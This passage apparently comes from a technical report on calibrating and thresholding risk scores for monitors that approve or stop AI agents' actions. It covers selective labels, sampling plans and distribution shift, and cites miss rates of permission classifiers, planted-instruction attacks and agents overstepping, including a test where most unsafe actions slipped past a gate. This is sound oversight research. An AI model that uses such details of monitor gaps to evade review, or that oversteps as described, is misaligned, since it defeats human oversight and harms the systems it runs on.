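| 4,000 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 1.3% to 4.3% | 0.1% to 0.9% | 4,300 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 4.3% to 8.9% | 0.9% to 2.8% | 2,500 |
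| 100 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 8.9% to 44% | 2.8% to 38% | 3,400 |
| 0 | 0.90 or more | 44% or more | 38% or more | 5,000 |

The lowest possible cost is 2,500 on all three scales. Real scorers can leave almost as few effective thresholds to choose from. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) had four language models estimate the probability that a program would be accepted in a programming contest. The models used as few as 8 distinct values, which left as few as 6 of 99 thresholds effective.

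### What happens if the number stays the same

Suppose the company's software contains the rule "stop above 0.5", and an engineer adds the pilot map (slope 0.8, intercept −2) without changing the rule. A recalibrated score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, so the matching raw score is:

σ((0 + 2)/0.8) = σ(2.5) = 0.924

Before recalibration, the rule stopped actions with a raw score above 0.5, but now it stops only those with a raw score above 0.924. In the example month, the 100 actions with a raw score of 0.90 now score 0.44, so they run without review. The cost rises from 3,400 to 5,000, even though the new scores are closer to the true frequencies. To keep stopping the same actions, the company would have to lower the threshold from 0.5 to σ(−2) = 0.12.

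Afrin and Shihab also kept the cut-off at 0.5 when they compared raw and recalibrated scores from language-model judges. A later section covers how recalibration affected the cost of the decisions.

### What a probability is good for

The main benefit of recalibration is that the company can calculate the threshold from its costs, as with the 0.02 derived earlier. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that no rule based on the score alone has a lower expected cost than applying the cost-based threshold to perfectly recalibrated scores. If the risk never falls as the raw score rises, Elkan's alternative of moving the threshold on the raw score works equally well.

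They also give a formula for the cost of skipping both steps. In the running example, each action on which the raw score leads to the wrong decision adds an expected 50 × |p − 0.02|, where p is the true share of harmful actions at that score. All other actions add nothing. Applying the 0.02 threshold to the raw scores sends two groups to review unnecessarily:

- 6,000 actions scored 0.05: 6,000 × 50 × 0.019 = 5,700
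- 3,000 actions scored 0.20: 3,000 × 50 × 0.012 = 1,800

The total of 7,500 is the 10,000 the company would pay minus the 2,500 it could pay. The scores of 0.40 and 0.90 are also badly calibrated, but they cost nothing here because they fall on the correct side of the threshold.

ECE counts all these errors, whether or not they affect a decision, so it is a poor guide to how much recalibration will improve decisions. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested this using six pretrained hate-speech detection models on 14 datasets at 11 thresholds. Their estimate of the avoidable loss closely tracked the actual gain from isotonic regression (r² = 0.88), whereas ECE barely correlated with it.

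A calibrated score remains useful when costs change. If the cost of a harmful action rose from 50 to 200, the threshold would drop to 0.005, and the company would know without a new search that it should review 4,000 actions.

When some actions could do more damage than others, recalibration can also change which ones the company reviews. Suppose it has time to review one more action, and must choose between one scored 0.90 that could do 20 units of damage and one scored 0.20 that could do 100. Multiplying raw score by damage gives 18 and 20, so the company would review the second. Using the observed shares of 34% and 0.8% instead of the raw scores gives expected losses of 6.8 and 0.8, so the first is the better choice. The invariance argument doesn't apply here because the company is no longer comparing the score alone with a fixed number.

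The same applies to combining scorers. Suppose scorer A rates two actions 0.9 and 0.5, and scorer B rates them 0.2 and 0.5. The first action has the higher average, 0.55 against 0.50. But if A's scores correspond to risks of 10% and 4%, and B's to 2% and 20%, the averages become 6% and 12%, and the order reverses. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about language-model judges, whose scales and offsets differ, and suggests isotonic regression on held-out cases as one way to put their scores on a common scale. A new judge's scores are also not directly comparable with an older one's. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) matches the mean and spread of the new judge's scores on 32 reference conversations, which makes the scores comparable but does not turn them into probabilities.

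Finally, the company can tell a human reviewer that an action has a 4% chance of being harmful, which means more than a raw score of 0.40 but may not change what the reviewer does. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed paid online participants a neural network's forecasts of rain or loan repayment. Isotonic regression cut the rain forecasts' ECE from 0.089 to 0.008, but recalibration alone was not enough to bring people's decisions into line with the forecasts. That took a further adjustment for the way people perceive probabilities, since they tend to overweight small ones and underweight large ones. By the study's formula, people treat a 4% risk as if it were about 9%. Participants' stated trust in the model was the same with every method. They were not experts and were not reviewing agent actions, but a reviewer of rare harms would see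 the low probabilities that people tend to overweight.

### Maps that change the order

Isotonic regression is an exception to the invariance argument because it can merge different raw scores into ties. In the earlier sample of ten actions, a threshold could stop any of 11 sets of actions before recalibration, but only five afterwards. The actions with raw scores of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 are now tied, so the company must stop all three or none.

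On the data used for fitting, these ties don't harm a cost-based rule. The ROC curve plots the share of harmful actions caught against the share of harmless actions stopped at every threshold. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that isotonic regression replaces this curve with its convex hull, the tightest boundary around it without dents. The thresholds that disappear are ones no combination of costs would have required. On new actions, though, some of the lost distinctions may have been real. Ties are also awkward when staff can review only 100 actions and 600 share the score at the cut-off. Breaking ties by raw score solves that problem. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* recommends Platt scaling when the ranking must be preserved.

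Histogram binning can reverse how two actions are ranked by risk. In the earlier example, 12% of actions scored 0.8 were harmful, but only 10% of those scored 0.9 were. A threshold of 11% on the binned probabilities would stop the actions scored 0.8 and allow those scored 0.9, which no single threshold on the raw scores can do.

Using different maps for different kinds of action also changes the order, and can help considerably. Suppose the 900 actions scored 0.40 consist of 300 deletions, 10% of them harmful, and 600 restarts, 1% of them harmful. A single map gives them all a risk of 4%, so the company reviews all 900 at a cost of 900. With separate maps, it reviews only the deletions, at a cost of 300, and the six harmful restarts it misses cost another 300, making 600 in total. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this variation in risk among cases with the same score "grouping loss". Retraining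 the model's last layer can reduce it, and in their hate-speech tests this saved more than any recalibration method did.

### Equal risk can call for different actions

Even a perfect risk estimate may not be enough to decide whether to intervene, because reviewers catch some harms more often than others. Suppose two actions each have a 4% chance of causing 50 units of harm, and a review is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 1 unit on average. Reviewers would catch the harm 90% of the time in the first action, an obviously destructive command, but only 20% of the time in the second, a subtle configuration error. Reviewing the first would prevent an expected 50 × 0.04 × 0.9 = 1.8 units of harm, while reviewing the second would prevent only 0.4, so only the first is worth reviewing.

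*Calibration Is Not Control* measures how much this matters for agents. Its main experiments use ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with two small models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) as agents. At a decision point, a controller can let the agent continue, hand the task to an expert planner built into the simulator, or quit. Success is worth 1 point and failure −1, with small deductions for a handoff and for each step, while quitting is worth 0. The risk scores predict whether the agent will fail at its task, not whether an action is harmful.

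Ordinary logs show only what happened after the option taken, so the researchers recorded complete runs, replayed each one to a chosen point, checked that the replay matched the original step by step, and tried all three options from there. Regret is the value of the best option minus the value of the one the controller chose, averaged over the test points. If a handoff would have been worth 0.87 and continuing −1.05, a controller that continues has a regret of 1.92 at that point.

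They recalibrated the agent's stated confidence and a failure score from a random forest trained on features of the run so far. After each recalibration, they chose new thresholds using validation data.

| Score | Map | ECE | Brier score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | None | 0.463 | 0.397 | 0.318 |
| Stated confidence | Platt scaling | 0.006 | 0.110 | 0.318 |
| Stated confidence | Isotonic regression | 0.022 | 0.110 | 0.318 |
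| Failure score | None | 0.060 | 0.096 | 0.358 |
| Failure score | Platt scaling | 0.047 | 0.094 | 0.358 |
| Failure score | Isotonic regression | 0.097 | 0.103 | 0.462 |

Platt scaling almost eliminated the confidence score's calibration error but did not improve the decisions. Isotonic regression made the failure score's decisions worse. It created ties, and the higher ECE suggests that it also overfitted.

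The failure score does poorly because it doesn't separate tasks the expert could rescue from tasks nobody could. Among test points with a failure score above 0.7, handing off was the best option in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds were mixed together along the whole scale.

Training a score to predict the value of a handoff, rather than failure, largely solved the problem. The researchers changed only this target and kept the features, model type and threshold selection method the same. Regret fell from 0.513 to 0.094. (These figures are averages over 26 separate runs, so they are not comparable with the pooled figures in the table.) A second set of test points, mostly from the middle of tasks, showed a similar drop, from 0.295 to 0.098.

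The researchers then ran controllers live on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 in place of the built-in expert. A controller that used the failure score handed off 48% of tasks, and 37% succeeded. A controller trained on the results of the different options handed off 35%, and 45% succeeded. Its average value was 0.020, barely above the −0.010 from quitting after the first step, so part of its advantage may come from giving up at the right time.

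The gains also depend on how useful the intervention is. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, the controller trained on the results of each option had a regret of 0.169, compared with 0.245 for the failure score. On two sets of reasoning questions, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer, regret fell by 0.029 and 0.019, and the second drop could be due to chance. When the ALFWorld expert took only two or three steps and then stopped, scores trained on a single handoff result did worse on average than the failure score.

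Other work on agents also distinguishes predicting failure from preventing it. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) estimate that even perfect prediction would raise success rates by only 4 to 8 percentage points, because interrupting an agent can derail a run that was going well. Some errors need no intervention because agents sometimes recover by themselves, as *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging an alarm on a coding agent by whether the response it triggers, such as a retry, fixes the failure.

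Risk alone is enough to decide whether to intervene when the intervention always works and always carries the same penalty. In one case in *Calibration Is Not Control*, the intervention replaces the model's answer to a reasoning question with the correct one, at a penalty of 0.1. Continuing is worth 1 − 1.5p, where p is the probability of failure, and intervening is worth 0.9, so the controller should intervene whenever p exceeds 1/15. The company's threshold of 0.02 depends on the same assumption about reviews.

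If that assumption fails, the company needs to know what a review would achieve for each kind of action. It could plant known dangerous actions among those reviewers see, or try the alternatives on a copy of its systems, since it cannot replay a deletion on its live database. In ALFWorld, trying both continuation and handoff took about twice as long as continuation alone. In a separate experiment with four options, running only a well-chosen quarter of the extra trials kept 92% of the benefit.

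## Which outcomes can the map be fitted to, and how many are needed?

Real logs don't contain the outcomes of blocked actions, which the company in our example has known up to now. If the company blocks a database deletion, nobody finds out whether the deletion would have done harm. Most known outcomes therefore come from low-scoring actions, but the recalibration map matters most near the threshold.

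### Stopped actions have no outcome

Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss the hearing only if the judge releases them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes the same gap in lending, where banks never see whether rejected applicants would have repaid a loan. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces a closely related problem in medicine to work from 1983 on "verification bias", which arises when only selected patients get the definitive test.

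Suppose the company automatically blocks every action with a raw score above 0.3. Its log for the month then holds 9,000 outcomes, 30 of them harmful, at only two scores (0.05 and 0.20). Platt scaling exactly matches the share of harmful actions at each score and extends the curve to the higher scores. The last column below shows the fit if three of the harmful actions had scored 0.05 instead of 0.20, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

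| Raw score | True share harmful | Platt map fitted to the log | Same, with three harmful actions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| 0.20 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 0.40 | 4% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| 0.90 | 34% | 49% | 20% |

Those three actions lower the 0.40 group's estimated risk below the threshold of 0.02, so the company would let 900 actions with a 4% risk run unreviewed. Isotonic regression does worse. It has no data above a score of 0.20, and scikit-learn's recalibration routine extends the last step to all higher scores. Those scores all get a risk of 0.8%, so the company would review nothing.

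Human review distorts the log in a different way, because reviewers let harmless actions run and stop harmful ones. If review is perfect, reviewers let 864 of the 900 actions scored 0.40 run and stop the other 36, which are harmful. Every high-scoring action in the log of executed actions is then harmless, and isotonic regression fitted to that log assigns a risk of 0.6% to every score of 0.20 or higher.

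Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated both kinds of gap with a perfectly calibrated model. When the chance of seeing an outcome depended only on the model's inputs, calibration plots stayed correct, but AUROC fell from its true value of 0.84 to 0.68 if hard cases dominated the sample and rose to 0.91 if easy ones did. When the chance depended on the outcome itself, AUROC stayed at 0.84 but the calibration plots were wrong. With half of the positive cases missing, the model appeared to overestimate risk. Human review creates this second kind of gap, so a high AUROC on the company's log would not be evidence that the map is right.

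The company can't tell from the log alone how much harm it prevented. Anywhere from 0 to all 1,000 of the blocked actions might have been harmful, so the base rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 10.3%. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates similar ranges for the risk of extreme losses. Narrowing the company's range requires an assumption about the blocked actions. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) assumes, in effect, that cases with the same recorded features carry the same risk whether or not someone stopped them. This assumption helps when a few similar actions were allowed, but not when a fixed cut-off blocks every action above it.

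Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use differences between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a stricter judge would have held, and their outcomes help to fill in the missing data. The company could do the same if it assigned flagged actions to reviewers at random and some reviewers approved more than others. Logs from manual approval may be useful, since Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code. An automatic classifier applies the same standard to every action, so a company that switches to one loses this source of outcomes.

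Refitting the map every month only on the actions that ran makes some errors permanent. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, warns that updating a model only on accepted cases may lead to suboptimal decisions. If the map underestimates the risk of restarts, they run, and refitting on the resulting harm corrects the error. But the company blocks restarts when the map overestimates their risk, so it never collects the outcomes that would show the mistake.

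Among studies of agents, the one by Zhang and colleagues addresses the gap most directly, by replaying runs to see what would have happened under the other options.

### Substitutes for the missing outcomes

The most readily available substitute is a reviewer's verdict, which records whether someone believed the action was harmful. If reviewers miss harm, the map underestimates risk. With reviewers who catch only 13.6% of harm, like Anthropic's paid testers, the 4% risk at a score of 0.40 would look like about 0.5%. False alarms make the map overestimate risk, and they matter more when harm is rare. At a base rate of 0.5%, reviewers who wrongly mark 1% of harmless actions as harmful produce an apparent rate of 1.5%, and two thirds of their "harmful" labels are wrong. Reviewers should give their verdict before they see the risk score, because otherwise they may follow it and make the scorer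 look better than it is.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using experts' decisions as labels only where the experts are consistent, assuming that consistency indicates correctness. An error that all the experts share would still become a label. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses standard measures for patients with a known outcome and, separately, experts' guesses for patients whose treatment left the outcome unknown. The company could likewise mark which labels are outcomes and which are opinions, then refit the map without the opinions to see whether it changes.

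Running a command in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the real one, shows what the command does even if the company then blocks it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Caper that takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs each proposed command there with networking switched off, and records which files the command changes, which connections it attempts and which credentials it reads. A language model compares these effects with the user's task and allows or blocks the command. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot.

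This can catch harm that isn't visible in the text of a command. For example, `make clean` runs whatever the project's build file specifies, which may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool would delete or overwrite a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of them with Caper, and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

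A sandbox shows only local effects, which limits its use for fitting a map. A migration on a shared database or a restart that disconnects customers may leave no trace there, and a command that needs the network may fail before it reaches its harmful step. If the company records such actions as harmless, the map's risk estimates will be too low for the actions with the widest reach. A single run can also mislead. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their replays five times, the best option changed at 4.2% of the test points in one simulated environment and 8.3% in another.

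Incident reports record real harm, but only harm that somebody noticed and traced to the agent. A deleted backup may go unnoticed until someone needs it. Suppose 30% of harms are reported within a month. If the map is fitted then, the other 70% are counted as harmless, so a true risk of 4% is estimated as 1.2%. For rare harms, this lowers the log-odds by about 1.2 at every score, and the company could add 1.2 to the intercept if it knew the 30% figure from older incidents. That correction fails if obvious harms are reported sooner than subtle ones, because the error then varies with the score. Waiting until the records are complete avoids the problem, but the agent or the scorer may have changed by then.

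Synthetic harmful cases can be produced in any quantity with reliable labels. They can be used to measure how the scorer rates the kinds of harm their author thought of, but they contain no information about the base rate. If the company mixes 500 invented harmful actions with 500 ordinary ones, Platt scaling fits an intercept suited to a base rate of 50%. If the true base rate is 0.5%, the intercept must fall by 5.3. The same caution applies to the map that Hossain and colleagues fitted to synthetic plans, since 103 of their 128 test plans were unsafe.

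Lowering the intercept doesn't correct the slope. If synthetic cases are more blatant than real ones, they get higher scores, and a map fitted to them will assign too little risk to the middling scores where real harm may lie. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, but 17% of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The two sets cover different kinds of harm, so the difference is only weak evidence that synthetic cases are easier to catch.

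### Letting a random share of flagged actions run

Corbin and colleagues propose overriding the model in a random share of cases. They trained models on hospital records to predict the results of three laboratory tests, and simulated an alert that advises doctors not to order a test whose result is predictable. If doctors follow the alerts, the results that are easiest to predict go missing from the data, and the AUROC measured on the remaining cases is up to 20% lower than the models' true AUROC. To prevent this, the simulated system withheld 5% of the alerts at random and gave each outcome observed as a result a weight of 20 (1 divided by 0.05). The weighted estimates matched the true AUROC, although they became noisier as the share of alerts withheld shrank.

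The company could let a random share of flagged actions run without review. An action scored 0.40 causes an expected loss of 50 × 0.04 = 2 if it runs and costs 1 to review, so releasing it costs one extra unit on average. The extra cost is 16 for an action scored 0.90 and zero for an action whose risk is exactly at the 0.02 threshold. Releasing actions costs least near the threshold, where the company most needs to know the risk. Releasing a tenth of the 0.40 group each month would cost an extra 90 units and yield outcomes for 90 actions, of which three or four would be harmful.

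This reasoning fails for irreversible actions. In the hospital, a withheld alert leads to an unnecessary blood test. In the company, a release might delete the customer database, and an average loss of 50 units is meaningless if one such deletion could end the business. The company should release only actions it can undo, such as a configuration change with a saved earlier version. Irreversible actions then have no chance of being released, so weighting the released actions cannot make them representative of the irreversible ones. A map fitted to reversible changes could be badly wrong for a deletion with the same score.

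For irreversible actions, the company can instead randomly sample actions across all scores and have an expert investigate each one before it runs. This yields verdicts rather than outcomes, but careful investigation should produce better verdicts than routine prompts do.

### How many outcomes rare harm requires

The precision of the map depends mainly on the number of harmful cases, h. If the company already knows the slope and fits only the intercept, the standard error of the intercept is roughly 1/√h when harm is rare. At a base rate of 0.5%, collecting 20 harmful cases requires labelling about 20/0.005 = 4,000 randomly chosen actions.

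| Harmful cases | Random labels needed at a base rate of 0.5% | 95% range of estimates when the true risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.8% to 4.7% |
| 20 | 4,000 | 1.3% to 3.1% |
| 100 | 20,000 | 1.6% to 2.4% |

Fitting the slope as well widens the range at scores far from those of most harmful cases. Related cases, such as near-identical deletions from one task, add less information than the same number of unrelated cases.

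Clinical prediction has the most developed guidance on sample size. A common rule of thumb for checking a risk model's calibration on new patients is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, or about 200 of each for a flexible calibration curve. If 0.5% of actions have the outcome, reaching those counts takes about 20,000 or 40,000 randomly sampled actions. Fitting a single number can take far fewer cases, such as the 16 that Afrin and Shihab used.

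Seeing no harm is weak evidence of low risk unless the sample is large. If 1% of actions are harmful, the chance that 300 random actions are all harmless is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Seeing no harm in 300 actions therefore rules out only rates above about 1%, twice the base rate assumed here. In general, if n random actions are all harmless, the upper 95% limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n. To show that the risk at some score is below the 0.02 threshold, the company needs about 150 actions at that score with no harm among them, or about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

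### A sampling plan with weights

The company can reduce the work by labelling every action with a high score and 1 in 50 of the rest. Each labelled low-scoring action then stands for 50 and gets a weight of 50. For the usual month, with its base rate of 1%, the plan gives these results on average:

| Raw score | Actions | Labelled | Weight | Harmful among labelled | Weighted harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
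| 0.05 | 6,000 | 120 | 50 | 0.12 | 6 |
| 0.20 | 3,000 | 60 | 50 | 0.48 | 24 |
| 0.40 | 900 | 900 | 1 | 36 | 36 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 34 | 34 |

The company labels 1,180 actions instead of 10,000. The unweighted sample gives a base rate of 6%, but the weighted estimate averages 100 harmful actions out of 10,000, which is the correct 1%.

Because the plan selects actions by score alone, it doesn't change the expected share of harmful actions at any one score. The weights matter for quantities calculated across scores, such as the base rate, ECE and the Brier score. They also affect Platt scaling, which can't match the shares in all four groups at once. An unweighted fit to the average sample gives the 0.40 group a risk of 3.9%, close to the true 4%, but predicts 134 harmful actions over the month when the correct total is 100. The weighted fit predicts the correct total but gives the 0.40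 group a risk of only 2.8%. Both fits put the same groups above the 0.02 threshold, so weighting doesn't change any decision here.

The savings leave poor information about low scores. In 55% of months, the 180 labelled low-scoring actions would include no harmful one. Any harmful one they do include counts as 50, so the estimate of 100 harmful actions has a standard error of nearly 40. Finding that 60 actions scored 0.20 were all harmless would not show that the group belongs below the threshold either, because the upper limit on the group's rate of harm would still be about 5%. Combining several months helps, provided nothing has changed over that time.

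Labelling all the actions scored 0.90 is wasteful, because a much smaller sample would show that their risk is far above 2%. The company could move the saved effort to the 0.20 group. *Hidden Tails* formalizes a similar idea, ranking possible new labels by how much uncertainty each removes per unit of cost. Whatever the allocation, the company must record the probability with which it chose each action. If staff label whatever looks suspicious, weighting cannot correct for the selection.

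### How many real harmful actions developers have tested on

Published error rates for classifiers that approve or stop coding agents' actions rest on few real harmful cases.

| Evaluation | Harmful cases | Origin | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, agent overstepped | 52 | Real sessions | 17% |
| Anthropic, data sent outside | 1,000 | Synthetic | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, planted commands | 1,053 | Staged, never run | 11% |
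| Trębacz and colleagues, agent overstepped | Not given | Synthetic | 9.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, planted instructions | Not given | Synthetic | 0.7% |

Anthropic's 52 cases are the only ones in the table from real use. The set is small because each case requires the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. The 17% miss rate is nine of the 52 cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs.

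The 52 cases alone would not be enough to fit a recalibration map, even with a risk score for each. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude harm that nobody noticed and give no base rate. Anthropic measured the false-alarm rate on a separate set of 10,000 real tool calls and doesn't report how many of those were harmful.

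OpenAI used real traffic only to measure how often its reviewer approves actions that users had also approved. Trębacz and colleagues measured safety on synthetic and existing test cases because, they explain, internal traffic contains too few dangerous situations. Labels are debatable even in those test cases. When the researchers added destructive deletions and data tampering to the tests with planted instructions, the catch rate fell from 99.3% to 90.2%, mainly because the reviewer allowed actions it rated as not serious enough to block. The researchers often agreed with those ratings.

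Anthropic has also examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model graded each session for the severity of harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions with the automatic classifier. These percentages cover only flagged sessions and depend on the model's grades, and Anthropic gives no counts.

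*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, found a much higher miss rate. It gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up old branches when some belonged to other users. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, 142 of them unsafe, and the permission system let through 81% of the unsafe ones (95% interval 74% to 87%, calculated by resampling whole tasks because actions within a task are related). A language model labeled each action by comparing it with a fixed list of permitted targets, and a human checker agreed with 44 of 50 labels. This 12% disagreement is tolerable when more than half of the actions are unsafe, but if only 0.5% were unsafe, it could produce far more false "harmful" labels than true ones.

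Of the 142 unsafe actions, 51 were file edits inside the project, which Claude Code allowed without running the classifier. Recalibration can't help with such actions, because they never receive a score. The classifier missed 70% of the 91 actions it did check.

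## Why can a threshold fail when the mix of actions changes?

A company fits its threshold to outcomes from one period and applies it to actions from a later one. Even if the scorer stays the same and every recorded outcome is correct, the threshold can fail because the actions have changed. Under covariate shift, the agent proposes a different mix of actions, but a given action is as risky as before. Under label shift, the base rate of harm changes, but harmful and harmless actions each look the same as before. Under conditional shift, the same action becomes more or less dangerous.

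Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, defines the first two formally. Let x be everything the scorer sees of an action and y its outcome, with P for probabilities in the source and Q for those in the target:

- Covariate shift: Q(x) differs from P(x), but Q(y | x) = P(y | x).
- Label shift: Q(y) differs from P(y), but Q(x | y) = P(x | y).

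Label shift also changes the chance of harm for a given action, but the company can calculate by how much. Conditional shift here means any change in that chance that a new base rate doesn't explain.

| | Covariate shift | Label shift | Conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm and miss rates | Usually change | Stay the same | Can change |
| Harmful share of flagged actions | Usually changes | Changes | Can change |
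| Recalibration map | Holds if the score captures everything relevant | Needs a new intercept | Needs refitting |
| Cost-optimal raw threshold | Holds on the same condition | Moves by a known amount | Unknown without new outcomes |

The probability threshold of 0.02 stays the same under all three shifts because it depends only on the costs of a review and of a missed harm. However, the raw score at which the risk reaches 0.02 can change.

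### Covariate shift

Suppose the company gives its operations agent more database work. Migrations tend to get middling scores, so more actions now score 0.20 or 0.40, but the share of harmful actions at each score stays the same.

| Raw score | Share harmful | Actions before | Actions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.20 | 0.8% | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.40 | 4% | 900 | 2,900 |
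| 0.90 | 34% | 100 | 100 |

The map is still correct, and a raw cut-off of 0.3 still gives the lowest expected loss, because only the top two groups have a risk above 0.02. But the share of harmless actions flagged rises from 9% to 29%, while the share of harmful actions missed falls from 30% to 19%. A company that chose 0.3 to keep false alarms below 10% would now have nearly three times its limit, and its reviewers would have 3,000 actions to check instead of 1,000.

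Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, calls covariate shift "rather benign" because a correct probability for each case needs no adjustment. But a recalibration map uses only the score, so it stays correct in general only if the score captures all the information about risk in the action's details, a property statisticians call sufficiency.

The score lacks this property in the earlier example, where 300 deletions (10% harmful) and 600 restarts (1% harmful) all scored 0.40. If the next month has 30 deletions and 870 restarts at that score, we expect 3 + 8.7 = 11.7 harmful actions, and the group's risk falls from 4% to 1.3%. Reviewing the whole group is no longer worthwhile, even though deletions and restarts are each as risky as before. The change in the mix of actions (covariate shift) has changed the probability of harm at a given score (conditional shift).

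### Importance weighting

The company can correct for this with its old outcomes by giving more weight to the kinds of action that have become more common. The weight of an action x is w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), its frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source. Among the actions scored 0.40, deletions fell from 300 to 30, so each gets a weight of 0.1, and restarts rose from 600 to 870, so each gets a weight of 1.45. The 30 harmful deletions and 6 harmful restarts in the old data then count as 30 × 0.1 + 6 × 1.45 = 11.7 harmful actions out of 900, which gives the correct new risk of 1.3%. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) traces the method to work by Shimodaira in 2000.

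Real actions differ in too many ways to count each kind. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, instead train a classifier to tell source cases from target cases, using equal numbers of each. If it gives a case a probability g of coming from the source, the weight is (1 − g)/g, so a case with g = 0.25 has a weight of 3. Calculating the weights requires no outcomes from the target. The company then fits Platt scaling to the source outcomes, but multiplies each action's log loss by its weight. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) applies the same idea to isotonic regression.

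Afrin and Shihab prove that, with exact weights, the average weighted loss in the source equals the average loss in the target, whatever the map. The proof has three conditions:

- The chance of harm for a given action is the same in both settings.
- Every kind of action in the target also occurs in the source.
- The scorer always gives the same action the same score.

The second condition, overlap, fails when the company gives the agent a new tool. If no action in the old data deleted cloud storage, reweighting that data can't show how risky such deletions are. Software that caps large weights will still return a map, but it will have fitted that map entirely to other kinds of action.

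Reweighting can also be unreliable when the old data contain too few examples of actions that are common in the new mix. Suppose 10 of 10,000 old actions deleted cloud storage, and 10% of the new actions do. Reweighting the old actions to match the new mix gives each of the ten deletions a weight of 100 and each of the other actions a weight of about 0.9. One harmful outcome among the ten then adds a percentage point to the estimated base rate. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², drops from 10,000 to about 925.

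Estimating the weights adds more error. Park and colleagues prove a bound on calibration error in the target that multiplies the source-or-target classifier's error by (1 + U)⁴, where U is the largest possible weight. That factor is 256 when U is 3, and about 100 million when U is 100. To keep the weights small, they also train the model to represent cases in a way that makes source and target hard to tell apart, but such a representation may also drop details that matter for risk. A simpler remedy is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the estimates less noisy but corrects less of the shift. The best power depends on facts the company doesn't know, such as how severe the shift is. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much of the theory avoids the difficulty by assuming that the weights are bounded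 or known exactly.

### Label shift

Suppose that during the pilot, attackers emailed the agent planted instructions, and 5% of its actions were harmful. The company then installs a mail filter that removes most of these emails, and the base rate of harmful actions falls to 0.5%. The harmful actions that remain resemble the earlier ones, and the harmless actions have not changed.

A threshold that flagged 90% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones will still do so if only the proportion of harmful actions changes. Moreo explains that when the distribution of actions within each group stays the same, so does the distribution of their scores. But the share of flagged actions that are harmful will change.

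| Per 10,000 actions | Base rate 5% | Base rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 500 | 50 |
| Harmful actions flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 950 | 995 |
| All flags | 1,400 | 1,040 |
| Harmful share of flags | 32% | 4% |

Reviewers used to find harm in one flag out of three. Now that harmful actions are rarer, they find it in one out of 23. A threshold chosen to cap the false-alarm rate or the miss rate still keeps that rate under the cap. But a threshold chosen by weighing how bad a miss is against how bad a false alarm is will now be too low, because an action with the same score is less likely to be harmful than before.

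Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The odds of harm at a score s are the base odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio L(s), which is how common the score is among harmful actions divided by how common it is among harmless ones. Writing π for the base rate and taking logarithms:

logit(p(s)) = logit(π) + ln L(s)

Label shift leaves L(s) unchanged, so the log-odds at every score move by the same amount:

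logit(π_new) − logit(π_old) = logit(0.005) − logit(0.05) = −5.29 + 2.94 = −2.35

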